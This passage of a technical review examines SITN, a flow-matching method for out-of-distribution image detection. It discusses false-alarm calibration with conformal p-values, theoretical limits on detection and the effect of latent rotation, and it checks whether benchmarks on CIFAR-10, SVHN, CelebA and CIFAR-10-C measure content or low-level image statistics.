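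The larger quantile probably does better because it makes SITN respond only to latent vectors that fit the Gaussian poorly. A density estimate treats any rare value as suspicious, so it would also give a high score to an image whose latent vector fits unusually well. Bomatter and colleagues point out that DoSE can't simply adopt SITN's rule, because its statistics have no single direction that indicates an out-of-distribution image.

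The choice of direction can make even SITN's statistics miss an anomaly. The earlier latent vector, with 55.4 in one coordinate and zero everywhere else, has a perfectly flat power spectrum. Its coefficient of variation is therefore 0, and it passes the test for correlation. The Anderson–Darling statistic easily detects it because 3,071 of the vector's 3,072 values are equal.

Bomatter and colleagues report separate results for the two statistics only on corrupted images. On these, the Anderson–Darling statistic was more sensitive to brightness changes, while the power spectrum was more sensitive to pixelation and motion blur. It is therefore unclear which statistic accounts for the results on the six dataset pairs.

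### Dependence on image complexity

A score has complexity bias if it depends on how simple an image is, whether or not the image is ID. To measure this bias, Bomatter and colleagues used the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted the scores of CIFAR-10 test images against the images' compressed PNG sizes. They fitted a quadratic curve to each plot. Such a curve can capture a two-sided score, which may be high for both very simple and very complex images. The likelihood, the two-sided test and DoSE depended strongly on compressed size, but SITN did not.

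Swapping the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets also tests whether a score measures only image complexity. If it did, an AUROC of 0.1 in one direction would become 0.9 in the other. The likelihood comes close to this, with 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.980 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. SITN scored 0.946 and 0.986, so it detects out-of-distribution images whether they are simpler or more complex than the in-distribution ones.

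The relationship is weak on average, but individual images can still be exceptions. Some of the CIFAR-10 photographs with the highest Anderson–Darling statistics have large patches of constant background, and a few such images would hardly affect a curve fitted to a whole test set. The analysis also considers only compressibility. Two collections that compress equally well can still differ in colour, contrast or local texture, and SITN might use those differences to tell them apart.

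### Computing cost

Running the flow backwards takes almost all of the computation, because the solver has to evaluate the neural network many times for each image. Sorting the coordinates and computing the Fourier transform each take on the order of $D\log D$ operations, which is negligible by comparison.

Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train each flow on L40S graphics processors and about 6 minutes to compute likelihoods for 1,000 images. They don't give a separate time for SITN, but it should be lower because SITN doesn't need the divergence of the velocity field along the path. Training the additional models for WAIC and evaluating their likelihoods took another 400 hours, compared with about 100 hours for all the other experiments on the six dataset pairs.

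## What a latent-space test guarantees and what it cannot

ID images alone are enough to limit the false alarms of SITN or any other score, even if the flow fits badly. Limiting missed detections requires assumptions about what the OOD images are like.

### Calibrating the false-alarm rate

Because SITN takes the larger of two quantiles, $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%, of ID images would score above 0.95 if its two statistics were independent.

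Bomatter and colleagues correct this by splitting the held-out ID images into two sets, $C_1$ and $C_2$. They use $C_1$ to convert each statistic to a quantile, then compute the SITN score of every image in $C_2$. For a nominal false-positive rate $\alpha$, they flag a new image if at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the images in $C_2$ score no higher than it does. Suppose $C_2$ has 2,500 images and 100 of them score higher than the new image. The other 96% score no higher, so a test at the 5% level flags it.

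Tippett's method doesn't need the second set because it assumes the two statistics are independent. It flags scores above $\sqrt{0.95}\approx0.975$. On CIFAR-10 test images, both methods gave false-positive rates close to the nominal ones, though Tippett's were slightly too low. Bomatter and colleagues then combined the Anderson–Darling statistic with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which also measures departures from a Gaussian distribution. Split calibration still worked, but Tippett's method flagged far too few images. In the extreme case where two statistics always have the same quantile, it would flag 2.5% of ID images instead of 5%, and so would miss more OOD images.

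Bomatter and colleagues also prove a bound. If $n$ calibration images are divided equally between the two sets, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of those images,

$$\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\alpha+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With the paper's 5,000 validation images, a nominal rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the right side of the bound is $0.050+0.118+0.027\approx0.196$. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a nominal 5% test flags less than about 19.6% of in-distribution images. Bringing the bound within one percentage point of the nominal rate would take about 1.06 million calibration images, almost 18 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

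The proof also has a small gap. It adds two error bounds that can each fail with probability $\delta$, so it establishes roughly 90% confidence when $\delta=0.05$. Reducing each bound's failure probability to 0.025 restores 95% confidence and raises the limit to 20.7%.

### A tighter guarantee from conformal p-values

The observed false-positive rates were much closer to the nominal ones than the bound requires, and the theory of conformal p-values explains why. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to turn any outlier score into a p-value using held-out ID data. If a high score $S$ indicates an OOD image, and the calibration set contains $m$ images $X_1,\dots,X_m$, the conformal p-value of a new image $x$ is

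$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: S(X_i)\ge S(x)\}}{m+1}.$$

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so the chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution, and ties between scores can only lower the chance.

Once $C_1$ has fixed the quantile functions, the SITN score is a fixed function of the image, so $C_2$ can calibrate it like any other score. The first error term in Bomatter and colleagues' bound measures how far their score could be from one based on exact quantiles. That difference does not affect the false-positive rate, because $C_2$ calibrates the score the detector uses. Without this term, the bound falls from 19.6% to 7.7%.

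The other error term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at every quantile. Near the tails, where detection thresholds lie, the error is usually much smaller. Bates and colleagues give an exact result from earlier work: for a particular calibration set, the false-positive rate follows a beta distribution,

$$\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\;m+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor(m+1)\alpha\rfloor.$$

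With 2,500 images in $C_2$ and a nominal rate of 5%, this distribution has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. The table compares the three guarantees at 95% confidence, assuming the published bound is correct.

| Guarantee | Limit with 5,000 images | Images needed for a limit of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound for SITN | 19.6% | 1.06 million |
| The same bound without its first error term | 7.7% | 37,000 |
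| Beta distribution | 5.7% | 2,800 |

All three rows assume that half the images go to each set. SITN's false-alarm control is thus much better than its published theorem suggests.

### One calibration set and many images

The 5% false-alarm guarantee for conformal p-values is an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and if it is unrepresentative, the error affects every later decision. Bates and colleagues note that with 100 calibration images and a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15%.

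They therefore adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid for the operator's own calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment turns a p-value of 0.025 into 0.038. It raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would raise it to about 0.040. (Bates and colleagues say more than 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040.)

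Very low false-positive rates are harder to achieve, and even more so with SITN because its highest scores are tied at 1. With 2,500 images in each set, about two images in $C_2$ would typically reach that score by chance. A new image with the maximum score would then have a p-value of about $3/2501$, or 0.12%, so an operator who tolerated only one false alarm per 10,000 ID images could not flag anything.

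Even a calibrated test can produce mostly false alarms when OOD images are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images are OOD, and a test with a false-positive rate of 5% detects 90 of them. It also flags 495 ID images, so about 85% of its alarms are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false by choosing the threshold from the whole list of p-values. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits this share on average over calibration sets.

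Fisher's method of combining p-values fails under the same conditions. When batches have three times as many images as the calibration set, a nominal 5% test using this method wrongly rejects about 20.5% of batches that contain only in-distribution images. The errors come from the calibration set that all the p-values share, so they add up instead of averaging out.

### Future data must resemble the calibration data

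All these guarantees assume that new ID images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, states this premise as exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration and test data must not depend on their order. It also cites extensions to covariate shift, but these require knowing or estimating how the input distribution has changed. If a camera ages, the operator may still want to accept its later images, but the calibration no longer guarantees their false-positive rate.

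The score must also be independent of the calibration data. Bomatter and colleagues used the validation images both to choose the network weights and to calibrate SITN, which strictly breaks this condition. The effect is probably small, because they chose the weights by average loss rather than SITN score, and their calibration held up on separate test images.

The guarantee on false alarms holds even if the flow fits the data poorly. A detector that ignores the image and draws a random number controls false alarms just as well, but it flags OOD images no more often than in-distribution ones. The good fit that Kurscheidt and Vergari require before using recalibrated p-values therefore matters for detection, not for controlling false alarms.

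### No score detects every foreign distribution

The power of a test is the share of OOD images it detects. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the likelihood reversal to model error, prove that for every score there is some OOD distribution against which its power is no higher than its false-positive rate. This holds even for scores that use the true ID density. The theorem requires only that the score doesn't determine the image almost everywhere, so that many different images can share a score. Any ordinary score that reduces an image's 3,072 values to one meets this condition.

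The proof groups images by their score. Within some groups, it moves probability from some images to others without changing the group's total probability. The result is a different distribution $Q$ with the same distribution of scores as $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$. At any threshold, the test flags the same share of images from both, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in the plane and the log-density as the score. They take each point whose coordinates have opposite signs and flip the sign of the second. The points now fill only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin haven't changed, so their log-densities have the same distribution as before.

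A similar construction works against SITN with an exact flow. Reversing the order of a latent vector changes neither its sorted values nor its power spectrum. Suppose a foreign source draws Gaussian noise, reverses the vector whenever the first coordinate is smaller than the last, and decodes the result into an image. The first coordinate of its latent vectors is then always larger than the last, which is true of only half of ID images, but its SITN scores have the same distribution as those of ID images. Comparing the two coordinates in ten images would be enough to detect the source, since the probability that ten ID images all show this order is 1 in 1,024.

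Each image from this source, like each image from the distribution in Zhang and colleagues' proof, could also have come from the ID distribution. This limits what the theorem implies in practice. If the ID distribution gives house numbers zero density, as Zhang and colleagues believe, a score based on the true density would detect every house number without contradicting the theorem. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every OOD distribution, but we can't use it to predict which realistic OOD images a particular test will miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors is useful only after specifying which OOD distributions matter.

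### Dependence without correlation

SITN checks the distribution of the latent values and their correlations, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, suppose we display a latent vector of Gaussian noise as an image and toss a coin to choose the top or bottom half. We then move the 1,536 values with the largest magnitudes into that half and the rest into the other, keeping their signs and shuffling the values within each half. The chosen half now has a standard deviation of about 1.36 and the other about 0.38, a difference that anyone looking at the image would easily see.

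The Anderson–Darling statistic doesn't change, because it sorts the values first. Each coordinate still has a standard Gaussian distribution, since the coin toss decides whether it gets a large or a small value. The signs are still independent, so any two coordinates are uncorrelated. Rearranging the magnitudes changes each lag's average contribution to $S_{\mathrm{CV}}^2$ but barely changes the average total. SITN would therefore perform close to chance on such vectors.

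A test of the squared values would easily detect this pattern, because the squares of neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.37, roughly 20 times the random variation expected in pure noise. Bomatter and colleagues suggest tests for other forms of dependence as future work.

Even with an added test for dependence between pairs of coordinates, we would still miss some departures from Gaussian noise. If we divide the coordinates of a noise vector into 1,024 groups of three, and flip the sign of the third value in a group whenever the product of the three is negative, each coordinate is still Gaussian and any two are still exactly independent. But all 1,024 products are now positive, which has a probability of about $10^{-308}$ in pure noise. Detecting this requires a test that checks the right groups of three.

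### Rotating the latent space

Two flows can assign the same likelihood to every image and still differ greatly in what SITN detects. This claim rests on an original derivation from the symmetry of the Gaussian prior, not on a published result.

Let $f$ be a flow, and let $R$ be a rotation of the latent space, drawn at random once and then kept fixed. Define a second flow by $g(x)=Rf(x)$. A rotation preserves lengths and volumes, so

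$$\log p_Z\big(Rf(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\Big(R\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)\right|=\log p_Z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The two flows define the same density, whereas Le Lan and Dinh's rotation exchanged the densities of two points. If $f$ maps ID images to standard Gaussian noise, so does $g$, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of standard Gaussian noise.

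A foreign image can have a latent vector $z=f(x)$ with the typical length $\sqrt D$ but an obvious pattern. Over the random choice of $R$, $Rz$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so it has the same distribution as a Gaussian noise vector of that length. SITN is therefore as likely to flag $Rz$ as it is to flag noise of that length.

In the earlier examples, a vector with 55.4 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere has an enormous Anderson–Darling statistic, but after a random rotation its values almost always look like ordinary noise. A random rotation would also typically lower the faint checkerboard's $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ from about 1.6 to near 1. Only a vector's length stays the same under every rotation, so SITN could still detect the narrower Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9.

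For a whole dataset, this result holds only on average over rotations. If all the foreign images share the same pattern, a particular rotation could make most of them look slightly unusual or slightly too normal. But equal densities alone are no reason to expect SITN to work. Its power to detect patterned vectors of normal length depends on how the latent coordinates correspond to pixels.

Flow matching does not choose this correspondence at random. If the data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, we can solve the flow equation exactly, and a perfectly trained model gives

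$$f(x)=\Sigma^{-1/2}x,$$

where $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the symmetric inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Of all the linear maps that turn these data into white noise, this one moves the data least on average, so each latent value stays closely tied to its own pixel. The whitening of Wang and colleagues, $L^{-1}x$, gives the same density but differs from it by a rotation.

No such formula is available for photographs, which are not Gaussian, but trained flows also seem to preserve the layout of the image. Bomatter and colleagues found that patches of constant background remained visible in the latent vectors, and Kirichenko and colleagues saw the edges of digits in theirs. Wang and colleagues' white-noise test relies on this layout because it uses only correlations along the vertical direction of the image, which would no longer exist after a random rotation of the latent vectors.

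A developer who replaces the network or the training method therefore can't assume that SITN's power will carry over, even if the new model has equally good likelihoods. Recalibrating on ID images would restore the false-positive rate but wouldn't show whether detection had worsened.

### The published analysis of missed detections

Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound missed detections without an assumption about the OOD distribution. They analyse one family of OOD distributions, whose latent vectors follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $a$ instead of 1. They also assume an exact flow and unlimited calibration images.

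Their printed definition of this family contains an error. It multiplies the ID density by $a^{-D}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1-a^2}{a^2}\lVert x\rVert^2\big)$, where $x$ is the image. To obtain the Gaussian latent vectors that their lemma requires, the definition should be

$$p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)=a^{-D}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-a^2}{2a^2}\,\lVert z\rVert^2\right)p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x),\qquad z=f(x).$$

The printed formula uses the norm of the image instead of that of the latent vector, omits a factor of two, and in general doesn't integrate to one. The rest of the analysis still applies to the corrected family, because it uses only the Gaussian form of the latent vectors. But the correction changes what the family represents. Bomatter and colleagues motivate the family by the intuition that OOD data are more likely in the tails of the ID distribution. In the corrected formula, the tails consist of images with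 long latent vectors, which need not have extreme pixel values.

Because the power-spectrum statistic ignores scale, only the Anderson–Darling statistic can detect these images. If $\gamma$ is the threshold on the uncalibrated SITN score that gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the share of OOD images missed is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}\;P_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big(F_{\mathrm{AD}}(S_{\mathrm{AD}})\le\gamma\big).$$

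Here $F_{\mathrm{AD}}$ converts the Anderson–Darling statistic to its ID quantile. The derivation assumes that the change of scale does not affect the power-spectrum statistic, even among images that pass the Anderson–Darling test. This follows if the two statistics are independent, which is nearly true for Gaussian noise. At a false-positive rate of 5%, $\gamma$ is then about 0.975, and so is the factor in front. SITN therefore misses almost as many of these images as the Anderson–Darling test alone would at that threshold.

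Bomatter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the Anderson–Darling test is good at detecting Gaussians with the wrong variance. For 3,072 coordinates, approximate calculations suggest that SITN misses fewer than one image in a thousand when $a=0.9$, but more than 90% when $a=0.98$. At $a=0.98$, the statistic averages only about 1.3, compared with 1 for ID images.

The length of the latent vector is a better statistic for this family. The ratio of the two densities depends only on $\lVert z\rVert$, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma a one-sided test on the length is the most powerful for any known $a$. With $a=0.98$ and a false-positive rate of 5%, this test would detect nearly half the images. The analysis therefore covers a case where a simpler test does better than SITN, but not the checkerboard patterns that SITN detected in the latent vectors of house numbers.

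## What the benchmarks measure: image statistics or content

No theorem limits SITN's missed detections in general, so the evidence for it is mostly its AUROCs. These come from pairs of datasets that differ in more than content. Images of house numbers, for example, also tend to be smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector could use either difference to separate the two datasets, and one couldn't tell from the AUROC which it used.

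### A linear test with similar results

The linear white-noise test of Wang and colleagues needs no neural network. It whitens each image using the pixel means and covariances of the ID images, then measures the correlation that remains. The table compares its AUROCs with those of SITN and of a white-noise test on the prediction errors of a deep autoregressive model.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | Linear test (Wang and colleagues) | Deep autoregressive test (Wang and colleagues) | SITN (Bomatter and colleagues) |
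|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.986 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | not tested |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.99 | 0.62 | not tested |

On the four pairs they share, the linear test and SITN differ in AUROC by at most about 0.01, and both average 0.88. Wang and colleagues calculated that sampling error alone could move their AUROCs by up to 0.011 in either direction.

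The two sets of results come from separate experiments, which may not have used identical images. Wang and colleagues resized and centre-cropped their images where necessary, while Bomatter and colleagues mention only shrinking the CelebA photographs. Bomatter and colleagues did not use the linear test as a baseline, so nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same images.

The results show that a test can reach an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without representing objects or digits. If an OOD collection had the same pixel means and covariances as the ID collection, whitening would turn it into white noise too, whatever the images showed. The linear test could then separate the two collections only if their individual images varied around the average differently. SITN's AUROCs on these pairs are therefore not evidence that it detects foreign content.

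They also aren't evidence that it can't. Two detectors with the same AUROC may make different mistakes. For example, each could miss 10% of the house numbers, but never the same image. SITN might also do better on pairs that Wang and colleagues did not test, such as those with SVHN as the ID data.

The two methods might behave alike, because a perfectly trained flow on Gaussian data is a linear whitening. Photographs aren't Gaussian, so a deep flow could add information. To measure how much, one could replace the flow with the linear map $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$ and compute SITN's two statistics from the result. If the AUROCs stayed the same, the 20 hours of training per flow would have contributed nothing on these pairs.

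The deep autoregressive test clearly beat the linear test on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.67. But the linear test did better on the other five pairs, and by a wide margin on TinyImageNet against SVHN. Wang and colleagues suggest using the linear test as a first step in a detection pipeline because it takes little compute. They also conclude that the differences that lead to high scores on these benchmarks are mostly low-level.

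Jiang and colleagues provide similar evidence from groups of 10 images. When they ran their two-sample test directly on pixels, without a flow, it scored 1.00 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The flow mattered more when SVHN was the in-distribution data.

### Traces of resizing

Some low-level differences between datasets come from how researchers prepare the images. A model usually needs all its inputs to be the same size, so researchers resize images when the datasets have different resolutions. DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the CelebA images instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images.

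When an image is enlarged by interpolation, the new pixels are predictable from the old ones, whatever weights the method uses. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 10 and 50, and a program doubles the resolution by inserting their average between them. The new row is 10, 30, 50. Every inserted pixel is the mean of its neighbours, apart from rounding, so a detector that checked only this property would separate images enlarged this way from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

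The fall in DiffPath's AUROC suggests that the blur from enlarging accounted for nearly all of the original result. Shrinking the faces also removed detail that might have helped, but a person can still tell a face from a truck at 32 by 32 pixels, so the images still differed in content and DiffPath didn't detect it.

DiffPath's design makes this kind of failure easier to understand. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, wanted to avoid training a new model for every ID dataset. They take an existing diffusion model and use it to carry each image step by step towards noise. At each step $t$, the network outputs a vector $\epsilon_t$, which determines how the image moves. One version of DiffPath measures how quickly this vector changes along the path:

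$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\partial_t\epsilon_t\rVert^2}.$$

The detector estimates the density of this number over in-distribution training images and flags images whose values are rare. With a model trained only on ImageNet, the detector scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.091.

This version of the detector keeps only the distribution of a single number from CIFAR-10, and collections with very different content can share that distribution. Heng and colleagues motivate the method with two Gaussians that have identity covariance and means $a_0$ and $a_1$. The path statistics are then proportional to the lengths of the means, and they argue that these statistics separate the Gaussians better as the means move apart. But if $a_1=-a_0$, the lengths are equal and the statistics are identical, however far apart the means are.

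Shrinking images is safer than enlarging them, but it still changes their statistics. CelebA photographs are 178 pixels wide, more than five times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Averaging blocks of 5 by 5 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a fifth. Keeping every fifth pixel instead leaves the noise unchanged and makes diagonal edges jagged. A detector that is sensitive to noise could therefore give different results for the same faces, depending on how they were shrunk.

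### Different content from the same source

Wang and colleagues test content better by comparing CIFAR-10 with the non-overlapping categories of CIFAR-100, because both datasets come from the same source. They left out vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100, so the OOD images show things such as flowers, furniture and trees.

The likelihood's AUROCs were close to chance. The table adds the AUROCs of other tests. In the two VAE rows, the white-noise test uses whitened reconstruction errors.

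| Model | Likelihood | Two-sided test | Compressed size subtracted | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.59 | not tested | 0.60 |
| VAE with 64 latent values | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| VAE with 512 latent values | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The linear white-noise test (the Gaussian row) fell from 0.95 against SVHN to 0.60. It hardly responded to a change of content that is obvious to a person. The test that divides by a background model also failed. With PixelCNN++, it scored 0.79 against SVHN and 0.89 against CelebA, but 0.45 against the CIFAR-100 images.

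The white-noise test did much better with the VAEs, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that such models can distinguish datasets with different content. It is the best result of this kind among the unsupervised tests reviewed here. However, datasets from the same source can still have low-level differences, since leaves and petals have different textures from trucks and horses. The linear test's weak result suggests that correlations between pixels are not enough to separate the datasets, but the VAE's errors may depend on other features of texture.

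The same test with the smaller VAE scored 0.67 against SVHN and 0.64 against CelebA, well below its 0.84 here. A researcher who chose a detector by its results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN would have picked the linear test, which is much worse on the CIFAR-100 images.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect CIFAR-100 with flows trained on CIFAR-10. They report results close to random guessing, without giving figures, and say the same of two earlier group tests. They don't mention removing similar categories, so their OOD images probably included close matches such as pickup trucks. But they test images in groups, which should make even a small difference easier to detect. They regard the two datasets as similar and argue that researchers need a way to measure how far out of distribution a dataset is, although under the formal definition CIFAR-100 is as much a foreign distribution as SVHN.

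SITN's performance on this comparison is unknown, because Bomatter and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues also checked, without using OOD data, whether each detector could separate held-out CIFAR-10 images from the training images. A good detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5, because both sets come from the same distribution. The four tests in the table passed. But with the standard PixelCNN++ settings, the background-model test had an AUROC above 0.9, so it mistook new ID images for OOD ones. Wang and colleagues had to change the model's settings before they could use that test.

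### Synthetic images with matched backgrounds

Wang and colleagues then tried to match the images more closely using BigGAN, a model that generates an image from a random vector and a code for an ImageNet class. Setting the code halfway between two classes, such as bus and vending machine, produces a hybrid of the two. They used the hybrids as ID images and ordinary BigGAN images of the two classes as OOD images.

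They built three such datasets, choosing the classes by hand so that the backgrounds were similar. Each entry below gives the AUROC of the likelihood, then of the white-noise test.

| Model | Sea snake and electric ray | Bus and vending machine | Elephant and magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.65, 0.59 | 0.61, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.64 |
| Gaussian | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.76 | 0.60, 0.62 |
| VAE with 64 latent values | 0.62, 0.66 | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.85, 0.76 |
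| VAE with 512 latent values | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.71 |

The plain likelihood, which fails badly on SVHN, was above chance in every case here and sometimes better than the white-noise test. Subtracting compressed size gave the best single result, 0.93 for the smaller VAE on elephants and magpies. The same correction scored 0.48 with PixelCNN++ on buses and vending machines. Wang and colleagues found that the OOD images in that dataset were slightly more complex than the hybrids, whereas the correction is meant for simpler OOD images.

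The linear test scored 0.76 on buses and vending machines, as high as the test with PixelCNN++, so matching the backgrounds had not removed all low-level differences. BigGAN may also leave traces when it blends two classes, since it was trained to generate one class at a time. A linear test is a useful control for any new benchmark of this kind. If it scores well above 0.5, a deep detector's success on the same data may not depend on content.

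### Mispronounced speech

Cao and colleagues examined a similar problem in speech by testing whether a flow could detect a sound that is wrong for the word. They used F5-TTS, a flow-matching text-to-speech model trained on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. The test data were 5,180 utterances read by 78 American children aged 6 to 11, with annotations of their mistakes.

A speech recogniser first divided each utterance into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Cao and colleagues then ran the flow backwards from the whole utterance to noise and scored the part belonging to each phoneme. Keeping the rest of the utterance as context accounts for differences in voice, recording equipment and background noise. They also computed relative scores, which compare a phoneme's score under two conditions.

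| Score for each phoneme | AUROC, absolute | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|
| Prior density of the latent values | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Length of the latent vector compared with its expected length | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Straightness of the path, by length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Straightness of the path, by direction | 0.516 | 0.738 |

The last two scores rely on the straight lines used in flow-matching training. Cao and colleagues expected correct sounds to follow straighter paths than mistakes. The score in the last row averages the cosine of the angle between the movement so far and the total movement from noise to speech, so it equals 1 for a straight path.

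Scores based on the latent vector alone were close to chance. Cao and colleagues conclude that the flow maps both correct and incorrect sounds roughly to Gaussian noise. In one example, a mispronounced vowel in the word "cat" received a higher likelihood than a correct one, while a sample of pure noise was easy to distinguish. The best flow-based score reached 0.738, but a method based on speech recognition reached 0.915. Speech recognisers learn to tell phonemes apart, so they have direct information about the content being tested.

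These results don't rule out SITN for speech. Cao and colleagues tested the density and length of the latent values, but not the Anderson–Darling statistic or the power spectrum. Neither density nor length can detect a pattern in a vector of normal length. The task is also harder than detecting house numbers. A child who says the wrong vowel usually still makes an ordinary speech sound, and F5-TTS's training data must have included many similar sounds. The mistake is that the sound doesn't match the text, so the statistics of the sound itself may be normal.

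### Labels don't settle what counts as foreign

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the features classifiers learn to separate labelled categories also often carry too little information about content to detect OOD images. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD images. A standard detector that measures distance in the classifier's feature space scored 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

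Even when a classifier has useful features, we may not know which ones to use. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one example classifier, the directions that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Choosing the best directions for a dataset requires examples of its OOD data.

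Li and colleagues extend the criticism to generative models, whose density does not account for how likely an input is under the OOD distribution. Like Zhang and colleagues, they show that a wrong model can detect OOD data better than an exact one. In their example, ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact ID density is equally low for large negative and large positive values, although OOD values are mostly positive, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far below zero ranks larger values as more likely to be OOD, which is the best possible ranking here and gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

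They found the same conflict in real data. When they fitted Gaussians to a classifier's ImageNet features and gradually made the fit worse, detection improved steadily. For RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, better in-distribution likelihoods did not consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images.

Li and colleagues make this argument about the likelihood, but SITN also learns only from ID data. The flow's training includes no signal that a new kind of animal matters more than a new kind of camera.

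### When low-level differences matter

Operators sometimes need to detect low-level differences. Wang and colleagues point out that X-ray images from different hospitals can differ in ways that affect diagnostic models, and they cite work by Zech and others on a pneumonia detector. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner still shows a chest, so an out-of-distribution detector that responded only to content would accept it. A warning would still be useful, because the diagnostic model might be less accurate on that image.

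Li and colleagues use images from different hospitals to argue that a model that handles the change between hospitals is often preferable to a detector that flags it. They also found that training a classifier to be uncertain about OOD examples reduced its accuracy by over 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not.

Which approach is better depends on whether the diagnostic model is less accurate on images from the new scanner. If it is, those images should go to a radiologist. If it isn't, a detector that flags all of them creates work without preventing errors. The detector's AUROC for separating the two hospitals can't distinguish these cases, because it is calculated without the diagnoses. Finding out requires measuring the diagnostic model's accuracy on labelled images from the new scanner.

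Wang and colleagues recommend developing detectors for particular problems, using whatever is known about likely OOD inputs. They also want benchmarks to include some cases that detectors cannot solve using low-level textures alone. A hospital, for example, could test separately on images from new scanners and on images of conditions absent from the training data, since a high AUROC on one is weak evidence of good performance on the other.

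## Corruption, drift and unusual members: where the tests fail

A detector can miss a shift that degrades the performance of the model it protects, flag a harmless shift, or flag an ID image that is merely unusual. Comparing two collections of photographs does little to distinguish these errors, because nobody measures how each image affects a downstream model. Artificial corruptions, medical scans and the latent vectors of ordinary photographs are more informative.

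### Corruptions that go unnoticed

The 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C change how a photograph looks but not what it shows, and each comes in five levels of severity. Bomatter and colleagues pooled the five levels, which gave 50,000 images per corruption, and scored the images with their CIFAR-10 flow. The table lists the AUROCs, sorted by SITN's results.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Two-sided test | DoSE | SITN |
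|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Defocus blur | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Saturation | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Zoom blur | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Brightness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Frost | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
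| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Shot noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
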